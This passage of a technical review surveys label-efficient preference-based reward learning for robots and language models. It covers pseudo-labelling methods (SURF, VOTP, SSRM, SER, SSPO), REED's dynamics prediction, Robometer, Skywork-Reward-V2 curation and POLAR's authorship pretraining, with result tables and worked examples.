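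One cause is the Bradley–Terry loss. If the label for A beating B is 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. STAR softens the label from 1 to 1 − ε, and the loss is then lowest at a gap of ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 4.6 when ε = 0.01. SURF with a 0.99 threshold starts training on an unlabelled pair at that same gap, where STAR would stop widening it. STAR also keeps the policy close to actions that the replay buffer supports, and the two measures together reduced the overestimate to 7%. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (2024) had already combined softened labels with a restraint on the policy and reported less overestimation.

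Pseudo-labels can't account for all of the 32% overestimate, because MRN, a method that doesn't use them, overestimated by 25% in the same test. The exact percentages also depend on the scale of the learned reward, which comparisons alone don't fully determine.

### Pseudo-labels from matching videos

The most direct evidence about learning from very few labels comes from Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They gave each method ten labelled pairs per task and a fixed collection of recordings. The policy had to learn from these recordings without trying anything new. Their own method, VOTP, also creates pseudo-labels, but by comparing videos instead of using the reward model's guesses.

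| Task | Ten labels only | With SURF | With VOTP | Simulated teacher labels every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 36.5 | 9.3 | 91.1 | 91.3 |
| Hopper, half expert data | 89.1 | 65.5 | 105.7 | 101.9 |
| Walker, half-trained policy | 32.4 | 64.9 | 66.3 | 66.9 |
| Walker, half expert data | 103.4 | 103.2 | 108.1 | 109.6 |
| Door Open | 36.8 | 74.4 | 84.0 | 90.4 |
| Drawer Open | 36.0 | 57.6 | 71.2 | 80.4 |
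| Plate Slide | 15.2 | 23.2 | 57.6 | 62.4 |
| Sweep Into | 36.0 | 40.8 | 57.6 | 59.0 |

The first four rows show normalised scores and the last four show success rates in per cent. SURF doubled the success rate on Door Open and helped on every other arm task. On the hopper, however, the policy was much worse with SURF's pseudo-labels than with the ten labels alone. Luu and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, as ten comparisons probably produced a reward model too inaccurate to label anything else. The failure was consistent across five runs, with a score of 9.3 and a standard deviation of only 0.6.

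VOTP starts with a video network that other researchers had trained on a large collection of how-to videos. The network turns each clip into a list of numbers, with similar lists for clips of similar behaviour. VOTP then uses optimal transport, a method that matches labelled clips to unlabelled ones so that the total distance between matched clips' lists is as small as possible. The result is a table showing how strongly each labelled clip matches each unlabelled one.

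Take one labelled pair, in which W beat L, and two unlabelled clips, X and Y. Suppose the match strengths are 0.4 for W with X, 0.1 for W with Y, 0.1 for L with X and 0.4 for L with Y. VOTP multiplies the strengths for one way of lining up the pairs and subtracts the product for the other way:

0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15

The largest possible result here is 0.25, so the normalised score is 0.6 in favour of X. With ten labelled pairs, VOTP sums the contributions from all ten and keeps the pseudo-label if the total exceeds a threshold, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 across the tasks.

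The reward model no longer labels its own training data, so its early mistakes can't become labels. Luu and colleagues warn that any bias in the video network may still carry over to the reward. VOTP is mainly useful when labels are very scarce. On the walking and hopping tasks, 50 to 100 labels without any pseudo-labels were enough to match training on the true reward, although the arm tasks needed about 1,000.

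Luu and colleagues also tested VOTP on a real robot arm, using labels from a person. With five comparisons, the arm lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts using VOTP and in five of ten using the labels alone. With ten comparisons, it opened a drawer in seven of ten attempts using VOTP and in five of ten using the labels alone. Ten attempts are too few to measure the gain precisely, but the reward curves also suggest an improvement. For a failed attempt at lifting the banana, the model trained on labels alone gave high rewards, while VOTP's model did not.

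### Adding imagined successes and known failures

A reward model can also learn from pairs whose winner is known in advance. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o-mini to create such pairs. Their system, RL-SaLLM-F, describes two clips of a robot arm as text and asks the language model which is better. It asks again with the clips in the opposite order and discards the pair if the answers conflict, which happened with 34% to 38% of pairs. The language model then writes an improved version of the winning clip, and the system stores this version as preferred to the real clip. The generated movements needn't be physically possible, because only the reward model learns from them.

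Tu and colleagues tested each source of data separately on four tasks. Training on the imagined clips alone often brought quick gains followed by instability. Training only on the judgements of real clips led to notably low success rates. Nearly all the real clips were failures early in training, and the language model struggled to rank them. On a button-pressing task, its choices agreed with a simulated teacher's 65% of the time without the imagined clips and 72% with them, probably because the policy improved and produced clips that were easier to tell apart.

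The test supports combining self-made data with outside judgements, but a language model made those judgements and also wrote the imagined clips. The experiment therefore can't show how much human comparisons would have added.

Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, start from poor behaviour instead. Their method, SDP, records 50,000 steps of random movement, labels every step with the lowest possible reward, and trains the reward model on these labels before the teacher answers any questions. The robot then practises briefly, so that the first questions aren't about the same random movements. Some labels are slightly too low because random movement occasionally earns a little reward, but these errors don't come from the reward model's own predictions. A person still has to judge that the recorded behaviour is poor, though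 a single judgement covers all 50,000 steps.

Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four existing methods, including PEBBLE and SURF, and tested each on nine tasks. SDP significantly improved learning speed or final performance in 23 of the 36 combinations and never made either significantly worse. REED also makes more use of unlabelled experience without guessing preferences, by training the reward network to predict the effects of actions.

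SDP has also been tested with sixteen people who weren't its developers. They compared clips for one or both of two pole-balancing tasks, giving 40 or 48 answers per training run. SDP significantly outperformed PEBBLE on both tasks in either learning speed or final performance. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on people who weren't also authors. SURF's published results all come from a simulated teacher that never makes a mistake.

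## Learning how the environment moves alongside preferences: REED

SURF adds comparisons labeled by the reward model, and some of those labels are wrong. REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics) uses only the teacher's comparisons, but also trains the reward network to predict the robot's state after an action. Every step the robot has taken provides an example for this second task. Katherine Metcalf and colleagues at Apple introduced REED in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* and tested it more widely in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*.

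### One network, two tasks

PEBBLE's reward network scores each step from the robot's action and its state, such as the positions and speeds of its joints. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't require the network to represent what the action leads to. Metcalf and colleagues think people judge outcomes rather than single movements, so they designed the network to represent outcomes too.

REED's network has three encoders. One turns the state into a list of numbers, another does the same for the action, and the third combines the two lists into a joint representation. From this representation, one linear layer predicts the reward and another predicts the encoding of the next state. The target for the second prediction is the state encoder's output for the state that actually came next. Both tasks train the same three encoders. The state needs its own encoder because the target must not depend on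 the robot's next action. Otherwise, as Metcalf and colleagues explain, the reward would depend on the policy.

The REED researchers tried two losses for the prediction task. Further layers compress the predicted next state and the actual one into shorter lists of numbers, p and n. Their cosine similarity, cos(p, n), is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

distillation loss = −cos(p, n)

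contrastive loss = −ln( e^(cos(p, n)/τ) / Σₖ e^(cos(pₖ, n)/τ) )

The sum runs over the predictions pₖ for other transitions in the batch, so the contrastive loss is lower when a prediction matches its own next state better than the others do. The constant τ is 0.005, so even a 0.01 increase in similarity multiplies a term by e², or about 7.4. Both losses treat n as a fixed target during each update.

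If the encoder gives every state the same list of numbers, the prediction always matches and the distillation loss reaches its minimum of −1, even though the network has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. The contrastive loss discourages it because identical encodings would make the wrong predictions match just as well as the right one.

Training follows PEBBLE's schedule, with a question session every 5,000 to 30,000 steps, depending on the task. At each session, the system first trains the encoders to predict next states, using the whole replay buffer, and copies the encoders into the reward model. Then, as in PEBBLE, the teacher compares new pairs, the reward model trains on the answers, and policy training resumes. Because the encoders train first, the ensemble has already learned from the robot's newest behaviour when it selects pairs for the teacher.

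### How one comparison can inform many rewards

Suppose a two-legged robot is tipping forward and can recover by moving either its knee or its hip, ending up in almost the same upright posture. A single linear layer has to predict nearly the same next state for both actions, which encourages the encoders to represent them similarly. The reward layer is also linear, so it tends to give them similar rewards. If the teacher prefers a clip containing the knee movement, the reward for the hip movement rises too, even if no labelled clip shows it. This would be a mistake if the teacher disliked the hip movement itself, for example because it strained a motor.

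The second task also uses far more data. Fifty comparisons, each between two 50-step clips, cover at most 5,000 steps, while a training run on the walking task lasts 500,000 steps. The encoders learn from all the experience in the replay buffer, but the reward layer still learns only from the comparisons.

### How much performance REED recovers

Metcalf and colleagues tested REED on simulated walking and running robots and on a simulated robot arm. They scored each policy by dividing the true reward it earned by the true reward earned by a policy trained directly on the true reward, then averaging this ratio over training. The score reflects learning speed as well as final performance, and can exceed 1. These are the results with an error-free simulated teacher.

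| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walker, walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Four-legged robot, walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Four-legged robot, walk | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah, run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah, run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
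| Arm, press button | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | collapsed | 0.49 |
| Arm, press button | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | collapsed | 0.65 |
| Arm, sweep into hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | collapsed | 0.21 |
| Arm, sweep into hole | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | collapsed | 0.47 |

The 0.83 for the four-legged robot comes from the 2022 paper and the later paper's appendix. The later paper's main table has 0.31, apparently because two entries were swapped.

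REED helped most on the walking and running tasks with 50 comparisons. Metcalf and colleagues say that it matches existing methods with a tenth of the labels, but the table supports this only for the four-legged robot. On the other two tasks, REED with 50 comparisons fell just short of PEBBLE with 500. When the robots worked from camera images, REED with 50 comparisons beat PEBBLE with 500 on all three tasks, although the scores were lower, and neither method got beyond 0.23 on the running task with any number of labels.

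REED's reward models also remained more effective than PEBBLE's when frozen and used to train new policies. On the four-legged robot, with 200 or more comparisons from the teacher, new policies trained on REED's frozen reward model did at least as well as the policies originally trained alongside it.

### Where the second task did not help

On the arm tasks, the encodings collapsed under the distillation loss. States in these tasks are very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9, so giving them all the same encoding barely raises the loss. The contrastive loss avoided collapse, but an ablation casts doubt on whether prediction caused the gains. PEBBLE with REED's separate encoders, but without the prediction task, scored 0.58 on button pressing with 2,500 comparisons, while full REED scored 0.49. It also beat REED on that task with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons. On the walking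 tasks, the separate encoders alone made little difference, so the gains there do seem to come from prediction.

Some of the benefit may come from having any second task. Metcalf and colleagues tested this on the camera-image tasks by training the encoder to match each image with an altered copy of itself, which teaches it nothing about the effects of actions. Averaged over the label budgets, this raised PEBBLE's score on the four-legged robot from 0.29 to 0.50. REED, which predicts movement, reached 0.64 with the same loss, so the altered images achieved more than half of its gain. On the walker, PEBBLE scored 0.09, rising to 0.20 with altered images and 0.43 with REED.

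REED was also less useful with a reimplementation of the 2017 method. On the walker with 200 comparisons, that method scored 0.93 alone and 0.78 or 0.81 with REED, depending on the loss. The researchers suggest that the 2017 method's policies learn too slowly to provide enough variety for the prediction task.

### Why prediction cannot replace comparisons

The prediction loss does not depend on what people prefer. Walking forwards and walking backwards obey the same physics, so a network could predict both perfectly without any indication of which one people want. If we reversed every answer the teacher gave, the correct reward would also be reversed, but the prediction loss on the same recorded steps would not change. The prediction task can make a preference easier to learn, but the preference itself has to come from the comparisons.

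Wrong comparisons still lower REED's performance. On the four-legged robot with 500 comparisons, reversing 10% of the answers cut REED's score from 1.10 to 0.58 with the distillation loss and 0.64 with the contrastive loss. PEBBLE fell from 0.56 to 0.48, so REED stayed ahead but lost most of its advantage. Learning to predict the environment can also interfere with learning preferences, because the two tasks share encoders. On the sweeping task with camera images, the researchers trained on environment prediction at only every fifth reward update, because more frequent training risked making the preference predictions less accurate.

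All these teachers were simulated. In 2022, Metcalf and colleagues listed a study with human teachers as a next step, but the later paper used no human teachers either.

### Robometer: comparisons as the second task

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model for many robots and tasks. The model takes a written instruction and a video, and its reward for each frame is an estimate of how much of the task the robot has completed. During training, it also predicts whether the task has succeeded and which of two videos follows the instruction better. Comparisons determine the reward in REED, but in Robometer they help train the shared network, while the progress estimate serves as the reward.

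The model started as Qwen3-VL-4B, a public vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. Liang and colleagues trained it on more than a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot, along with some videos of people. A program built the training targets from information already in the recordings, without anyone comparing pairs of videos.

| Target | What people supplied | What the program derived |
|---|---|---|
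| Progress | Successful demonstrations, and a rough point at which the task ends | A value rising evenly to 1 over the video |
| Success | The same | 0 before the end of the task, 1 from then on |
| Better of two attempts at one task | Success or failure labels, or partial scores | The more successful attempt wins |
| Better of two videos of different tasks | An instruction for each video | The video that matches the chosen instruction wins, and the other gets zero progress |
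| Better of a normal and a rewound video | A successful demonstration | The normal video wins, and progress falls while the other one rewinds |

To find where tasks end, the researchers watched ten videos from each data source, which took about two minutes per source. The graded scores from human evaluators came from RoboArena, a collection of robot tests that makes up about 1% of the recordings. People provided only some of the success and failure labels. A vision-language model labelled other recordings, and the researchers created some failures by adding random noise to a simulated robot's actions.

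To compute its comparison loss, Robometer reads both videos together and outputs one probability that the first is better, instead of scoring each video alone as with the Bradley–Terry loss. Switching to the Bradley–Terry loss lowered Kendall's τ on unfamiliar scenes from 0.64 to 0.33. Kendall's τ measures how well the rewards rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one.

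### What the comparisons added

When the model was trained mainly to estimate progress, without comparisons, its ranking score on unfamiliar scenes was only 0.31. Its progress estimates still rose steadily during successful videos, with a correlation of 0.93 with time. The model had probably learned how a successful attempt unfolds, but not how a failure differs. Adding comparisons built only from successful recordings raised the ranking score to 0.54, and adding failed recordings raised it to 0.64. Across these steps, the average gap between the final rewards of successful and failed attempts grew from 0.08 to 0.24 and then to 0.32.

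Liang and colleagues also removed one kind of comparison at a time. Leaving out rewound videos, which need no failure labels or human scores, lowered the ranking score most, to 0.48. The score was 0.56 without pairs from different tasks and 0.59 without pairs of better and worse attempts.

Better rankings also led to better policies. On two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, policies learned faster from the full model than from versions trained without failed recordings or without comparisons. They needed a quarter to half as much experience as policies that received a reward only on success.

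On a real robot arm, the researchers used Robometer to improve an existing policy that moved a bowl from a dish rack to the table in 20% of attempts. After about 40 minutes of practice, it succeeded in 85%. With RoboReward, an earlier reward model, it reached 55%. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then adding the lid, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the bowl result, 17 successes against 11, suggests that Robometer works better but doesn't show precisely by how much. During practice on the bowl task, RoboReward wrongly detected success 45 times, often when the arm had moved the wrong object, while Robometer never did.

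These real-world tests don't isolate the effect of comparisons, because the two reward models also differed in their training data. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, its ranking score was 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the RoboReward model of the same size.

Robometer's comparisons are mostly about whether a robot completed its task, which demonstrations and instructions already specify. They contain little information about which way of doing the task people prefer when several would succeed. The model also uses only video, so it can miss a weak grip or excessive force until the effects are visible.

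## Language reward models that label their own training data

Pseudo-labels suit language models well because a model can easily generate unlabelled pairs by writing two answers to any prompt. Large public preference datasets also make the method easy to test. Researchers hide most of the labels, let a reward model fill them in, and compare the resulting model with one trained on all the real labels.

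Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling (SSRM) and Self-Evolved Reward Learning (SER) were both tested this way. Both use a fixed collection of answers, so a mistaken reward model can't add more of the behaviour it overrates, whereas it could in SURF. Some of the hidden labels came from GPT-4 rather than people, because both methods use the UltraFeedback dataset, which contains GPT-4's ratings.

### SSRM: label, filter, retrain

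*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses reward models that read a prompt and two answers together and reply "A" or "B". The model's confidence is the probability it gives to that letter.

1. The reward model trains on a small labelled set, the seed.
2. It picks the better answer in every unlabelled pair.
3. A program keeps the pairs on which its confidence is at least 0.8.
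4. A new reward model trains on the seed plus the pairs that passed, and the cycle returns to step 2.

Without the filter, the new model would only learn to copy the old one's choices. A threshold of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, which is much looser than SURF's 99 to 1. Each round restarts from the original language model, because language models tend to overfit when they train on the same data more than once. Only the pseudo-labels carry over between rounds.

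The main experiments used 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets. Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, was given labels for a quarter of them (175,000), and the other 525,000 served as its unlabelled pool. Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, was given labels for a sixteenth (about 44,000), which left 656,000 unlabelled. The third model, PairRM, was already a reward model, so it was given no new labels and used a separate pool of 990,000 pairs. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent.

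| Stage | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B | PairRM 0.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 48.3 | 52.0 | 58.0 |
| Seed labels only | 52.4 | 68.8 | no seed |
| Round 1 | 55.3 | 79.0 | 68.7 |
| Round 2 | 62.2 | 82.8 | 69.0 |
| Round 3 | 62.5 | 84.2 | 70.1 |
| All the real labels | 65.8 | 86.2 | not tested |

Self-labelling closed about three-quarters of the gap between the seed and the full set of labels for Gemma, and nearly nine-tenths of it for Llama. Llama's result is less impressive than it looks, because the same model reached 83.7 with a quarter of the real labels and no self-labelling. The other 525,000 real labels would have added only 2.5 points. Three rounds of self-labelling thus helped about as much as quadrupling the seed. He and colleagues chose the smaller seed for Llama because a quarter of the labels left so little room to improve.

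More pairs passed the filter as the model's confidence rose. For Llama, about 51,000 pseudo-labels (8% of the pool) passed in the first round and 308,000 (47%) in the third.

To test the effect on a policy, He and colleagues labelled the same pairs with Gemma's seed and third-round reward models. They then trained a policy on each set of labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones without reinforcement learning. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of ten, the untrained policy scored 1.41. Training on the seed model's labels raised the score to 1.76, and training on the third-round model's labels raised it to 2.29. All three scores are very poor, and the researchers did not train a policy on the real labels for comparison.

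### SER: changing the rule as the model learns

*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model that scores each answer separately, from 0 to 1, and treats the score as the probability that the answer is good. Before each round, the model scores both answers in every unlabelled pair, and these scores determine the model's "learning status".

- If enough pairs have one answer above 0.55 and the other below 0.45, the model can tell good answers from bad ones. It trains on those pairs.
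- Otherwise, the program looks for pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.3, even if both answers look good or both look bad. If there are enough, the model trains on those.
- If too few pairs pass either test, training stops.

For HH-RLHF, about 600 pairs counted as enough. A pair with scores of 0.58 and 0.41 passes the first test. A pair with scores of 0.95 and 0.60 fails it because both answers look good, but passes the second. The first two rounds used the first test, and the third round used the second. Pairs from earlier rounds stay in the training set. The loss for a pair falls to zero once the preferred answer's score exceeds the other's by a fixed margin, so the model stops learning from pairs it already separates well.

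The first rule barely tests confidence, since 0.56 and 0.44 would pass. Huang and colleagues also tried cut-offs of 0.65 and 0.35, and 0.75 and 0.25, but the loosest pair gave the most consistent improvement.

The labelled seed was 15% of the pairs reserved for reward modelling. Only the helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF were used, which gives about 11,500 labelled pairs and 65,000 unlabelled ones for that dataset. The next table shows pairwise accuracy averaged over three base models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B).

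| Dataset | Source of labels | Seed only | After SER | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Human raters | 57.5 | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| Summarize | Human raters | 59.0 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 63.5 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| Stack Overflow | Users' votes | 67.6 | 70.0 | 69.4 |

On the first three datasets, SER gained 9.7 points on average. Huang and colleagues report that the first round added 4.5 points on average and the second added the least. With Llama 2 13B on UltraFeedback, the second round lowered accuracy, but switching to the second rule in the third round raised it again. Stack Overflow is a weak test of whether pseudo-labels can replace real ones, because the real labels beyond the seed added less than two points.

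Two further runs used Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF. With 60% of the human labels, SER reached 71.8%, slightly above the 70.5% from using all of them. With a 15% seed labelled by GPT-4o, it reached 67.6%, only one point below the 68.6% from a seed labelled by people.

The method used more human input than the 15% figure suggests. Before any reward modelling, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on the answers people had preferred in another 30% of the dataset. For HH-RLHF, this brings the share of human choices used to about 40%. The reward model trained on all the labels started from the same fine-tuned model, so comparing it with the self-labelling model is still fair.

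Huang and colleagues then trained policies by reinforcement learning on HH-RLHF and had GPT-4o compare the answers. On MT-Bench questions, the Llama 3 policy trained on SER's reward model won 96 comparisons, tied 110 and lost 114 against a policy trained on the all-labels reward model. The Mistral policy won 61, tied 214 and lost 45. Differences this small could be chance. Against the fine-tuned models they started from, the Llama 3 policy won 116 to 92 and the Mistral policy won 73 to 48. But Huang and colleagues don't report results for a policy trained on the seed reward model, so these results don't show how much self-labelling contributed.

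### When self-labelling adds something

A reward model can learn from its own labels. Suppose it has learned from the seed data only that a good answer addresses the question. It will be confident about a pair in which one answer fixes the user's bug and the other is off topic. The better answer in such pairs will often have other good qualities, such as code that runs. A new model trained on thousands of these pairs can learn to favor working code, and it can then judge pairs in which both answers address the question.

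Self-labeling only works if the confident labels are mostly right. The seed model has to be better than chance, and its accuracy has to rise with its confidence. He and colleagues checked this for Gemma using the hidden labels. The seed model was underconfident: its choices were right more often than its probabilities implied, so the 0.8 threshold was safer than it looked. After three rounds, the probabilities matched the actual accuracy more closely.

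Huang and colleagues present a theorem with similar conditions. If the seed is right more than half the time, both overall and on its confident predictions, then accuracy never falls from one round to the next and eventually settles. But the proof assumes that retraining on mostly correct labels can't make the model worse, and the fall in Llama 2 13B's accuracy shows that it can. They acknowledge that the method still needs a rigorous analysis.

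Even if the theorem held, accuracy could stay unchanged. Suppose the longer answer is better in 65% of pairs, and the seed model has learned only to prefer longer answers. It is most confident when one answer is much longer. If the longer answer is still better in only 65% of those pairs, the seed model meets both conditions, yet every pseudo-label favours the longer answer. The next model learns the same rule more firmly and stays at 65%. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but training on pseudo-labels reinforces a consistent bias, as in the example of SURF and the fast robot arm.

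SSRM's results contain a possible example. RewardBench's ordinary chat category tends to favour longer answers, while its hard chat category tends to favour simpler ones. Over three rounds, PairRM's score rose from 90.2% to 91.5% on the ordinary category but fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, below chance, on the hard one. Its overall average still rose by 12 points, mainly because its safety score rose from 39.8% to 88.9%.

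A poor score after self-labelling can have causes other than bad pseudo-labels. Gemma stayed at about 36% on the hard chat category, but it reached only 37.5% with all the real labels. Llama rose from 40.8% to 59.2%, so a seed that starts below chance on one kind of question can still end above it. Telling these cases apart requires some real labels for each kind of question.

*GRAM-R²* (2026) also applies self-training to unlabelled pairs, but its reward model writes a rationale along with each preference. A reader can check the rationale for signs of bias, although a convincing explanation may not reflect how the model chose.

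### What a reward threshold guarantees

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, label single answers instead of pairs, which lets them use ordinary collections of questions and answers. Their method, SSPO, has no separate reward model. An answer's reward is the average log-probability that the policy gives to its tokens (words or parts of words), multiplied by a constant. SSPO pseudo-labels unpaired answers as winners if their reward is above a threshold and as losers if it is below, and training pushes the two groups further apart. It sets the threshold where it would misclassify the fewest answers from the labelled pairs. Training starts with the labelled pairs alone and gradually gives more weight to the pseudo-labels.

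The paper's theorem concerns n labelled pairs. It assumes that the losing answers' rewards are independent draws from one distribution, with mean μₗ, and the winning answers' rewards are independent draws from another, with a higher mean μ_w. Both distributions must be sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are no more common than a normal curve with spread σₗ or σ_w would allow. Now choose distances t₁ and t₂ so that μₗ + t₁ = μ_w − t₂, and call that meeting point δ. If

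n × (e^(−t₁²/2σₗ²) + e^(−t₂²/2σ_w²)) ≤ α

then, with probability at least 1 − α, every losing answer in the labelled set scores at or below δ and every winning answer scores at or above it. The first exponential limits the chance that any one losing answer lands on the wrong side of δ, and the second does the same for a winning answer. Multiplying by n limits the chance that any of them does.

The condition is very hard to meet. With 611 pairs, a 5% chance of failure and the same spread σ for both groups, t₁ and t₂ must each be about 4.5σ, so the two means must be 9σ apart. If the rewards were independent and normally distributed, a model with 70% pairwise accuracy would have means only about 0.74σ apart. Adding labelled pairs makes the condition harder to meet, because more answers could violate it. Every winning answer also has to outscore every losing answer to every other prompt, although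 the loss on the labelled pairs only compares answers to the same prompt.

The theorem covers only the labelled pairs. It gives no guarantee about the unpaired answers, which need pseudo-labels and may come from a different distribution. Lee and colleagues describe the theorem as a conceptual foundation for cases where the model already separates good answers from bad ones by a wide margin.

The SSPO experiments suggest that almost all of the improvement came from training on more answers, rather than from using pseudo-labels to sort them into winners and losers. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on 611 pairs from UltraFeedback and 20,786 unpaired chat answers, then measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark that uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and corrects for length. DPO on the 611 pairs alone reached 17.0%, and SSPO reached 26.7%. A simpler method reached 26.5% by combining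 DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the unpaired answers, which treats them all as good. With ten times as many pairs, SSPO scored 30.0% and the simpler method scored 29.5%.

### Skywork-Reward-V2: human labels that guide automatic ones

SSRM and SER use real labels at the start and then rely on the reward model's own labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept people involved for longer and focused their work on the pairs that the reward model got wrong. Its 40 million preference pairs came from more than 40 public sources and already had labels, many of them from language models, so the main task was to decide which labels to trust.

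The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs and ran for eight rounds.

1. People verified the labels on some pairs. They could use search engines and language models, but had to make the final judgement themselves.
2. A reward model trained on labels from language models, and the team tested it on the human-verified pairs.
3. For each human-verified pair, the program fetched similar unverified ones. It fetched eight if the reward model had chosen wrongly, but only one if the model had given the right answer a probability of 0.9.
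4. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in their prompts as examples.

This is nearly the opposite of SSRM, which adds to its training data the pairs its reward model labels with the most confidence. Labels on the pairs a model gets wrong can correct it, but they have to come from a source other than the model.

Liu and colleagues automated the second stage. They trained a "gold" reward model on the human-verified pairs alone, then used it, the best reward model from the first stage, and a group of language models to filter the remaining millions of pairs. The final training set had 26 million pairs, of which people had fully verified fewer than 500,000. That number may be much lower, since the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total.

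The resulting reward models use the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with the new 8-billion-parameter model raised a Llama 3.1 8B policy's average on four chat benchmarks from 33.2 to 40.9, while training with an earlier Skywork reward model of the same size lowered it to 31.6.

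These gains depended on curation as well as quantity. In tests with an early version of the dataset, about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the 70-billion-parameter model, while adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the seed reward model.

Liu and colleagues tested the human contribution in the first round only, because repeating the whole process would have taken too long. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be noise, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar human-verified examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using their unaided labels.

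A separate experiment varied the help annotators received. The seed reward model scored 71.0. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score to 71.4. The score rose to 72.1 when annotators also had a language model's notes on the type of task and what a good answer would need, and to 74.2 with the full protocol, which included search engines and language models. So the unaided comparisons that most preference datasets rely on added little, and much of the benefit of human labels came when annotators had tools to check facts.

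The second stage shows that a labelling model's training data affects how reliable its labels are. The team checked a sample of the filter's decisions against human judgement. When two earlier Skywork reward models both rejected an existing label, people agreed with them 60% of the time. People agreed with the gold reward model 88% of the time, and with the gold and first-stage models together 92% of the time. An ordinary reward model is thus not much better than chance at overruling labels, even though it may score well on benchmarks.

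The human labels mostly cover questions people can agree on. Annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs, followed guidelines written for each pair instead of their own taste, and discarded pairs they couldn't judge. About three-quarters of the pairs were objective. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may miss minority preferences.

They also say that fully automatic curation didn't give satisfactory results. In the early rounds they used language models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models of the time on the whole dataset. Today's models are far more capable, so the 0.1-point gain from language models alone may underestimate what automatic labelling could now achieve.

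## Learning to tell models apart before seeing human rankings: POLAR

SSRM and SER guess which of two unlabelled answers is better, and some of their guesses are wrong. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, by Shihan Dou and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, describes POLAR (policy discriminative learning), which starts with a task whose answers a program can always check. Using a huge collection of machine-written text, the network learns to tell whether two texts came from the same language model, or policy. It then learns from 150,000 human rankings which differences people care about. To score a policy's answer, it also reads a reference answer to the same prompt, and gives a higher score if the two seem to come from similar policies.

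### Pretraining on authorship

A program takes the opening of a document from an ordinary pretraining corpus and picks two language models at random from a pool. Model A continues the text twice and model B continues it once. A's first continuation becomes the reference, and the network should score A's second continuation above B's. If s is the score of A's second continuation and d is the score of B's, then

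loss = ln(1 + e^−(s − d))

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with authorship in place of preference.

Suppose the opening is the first line of a bread recipe. Both of A's continuations are numbered steps with weights in grams, while B's is a chatty paragraph that measures in cups. If the network scores A's second continuation −2.0 and B's −3.1, the correct match gets a probability of 0.75, and the loss is 0.29. Swapping the scores would raise the loss to 1.39, and training would push the network to use clues such as the numbered steps. The loss doesn't depend on which recipe makes better bread.

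The pool contained 184 models: 53 base models, 53 chat models, and 78 checkpoints saved during the training of a single base model, InternLM3-8B. Dou and colleagues had to carefully choose the sampling temperature, which controls how random the text is. Low temperatures made the continuations too similar, and high temperatures distorted each model's characteristic behaviour. When some models got stuck repeating themselves, the researchers shortened the loops but kept traces of them, because a tendency to loop also helps identify a model.

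The two POLAR reward models both started from existing InternLM2.5 language models. POLAR-1.8B, with 1.8 billion parameters, was pretrained on 0.94 trillion tokens, and POLAR-7B on 3.6 trillion. Pretraining the larger model took about 175 hours on 912 GPUs. The later training on human rankings took half an hour on 16 GPUs.

### Why similarity can serve as a reward

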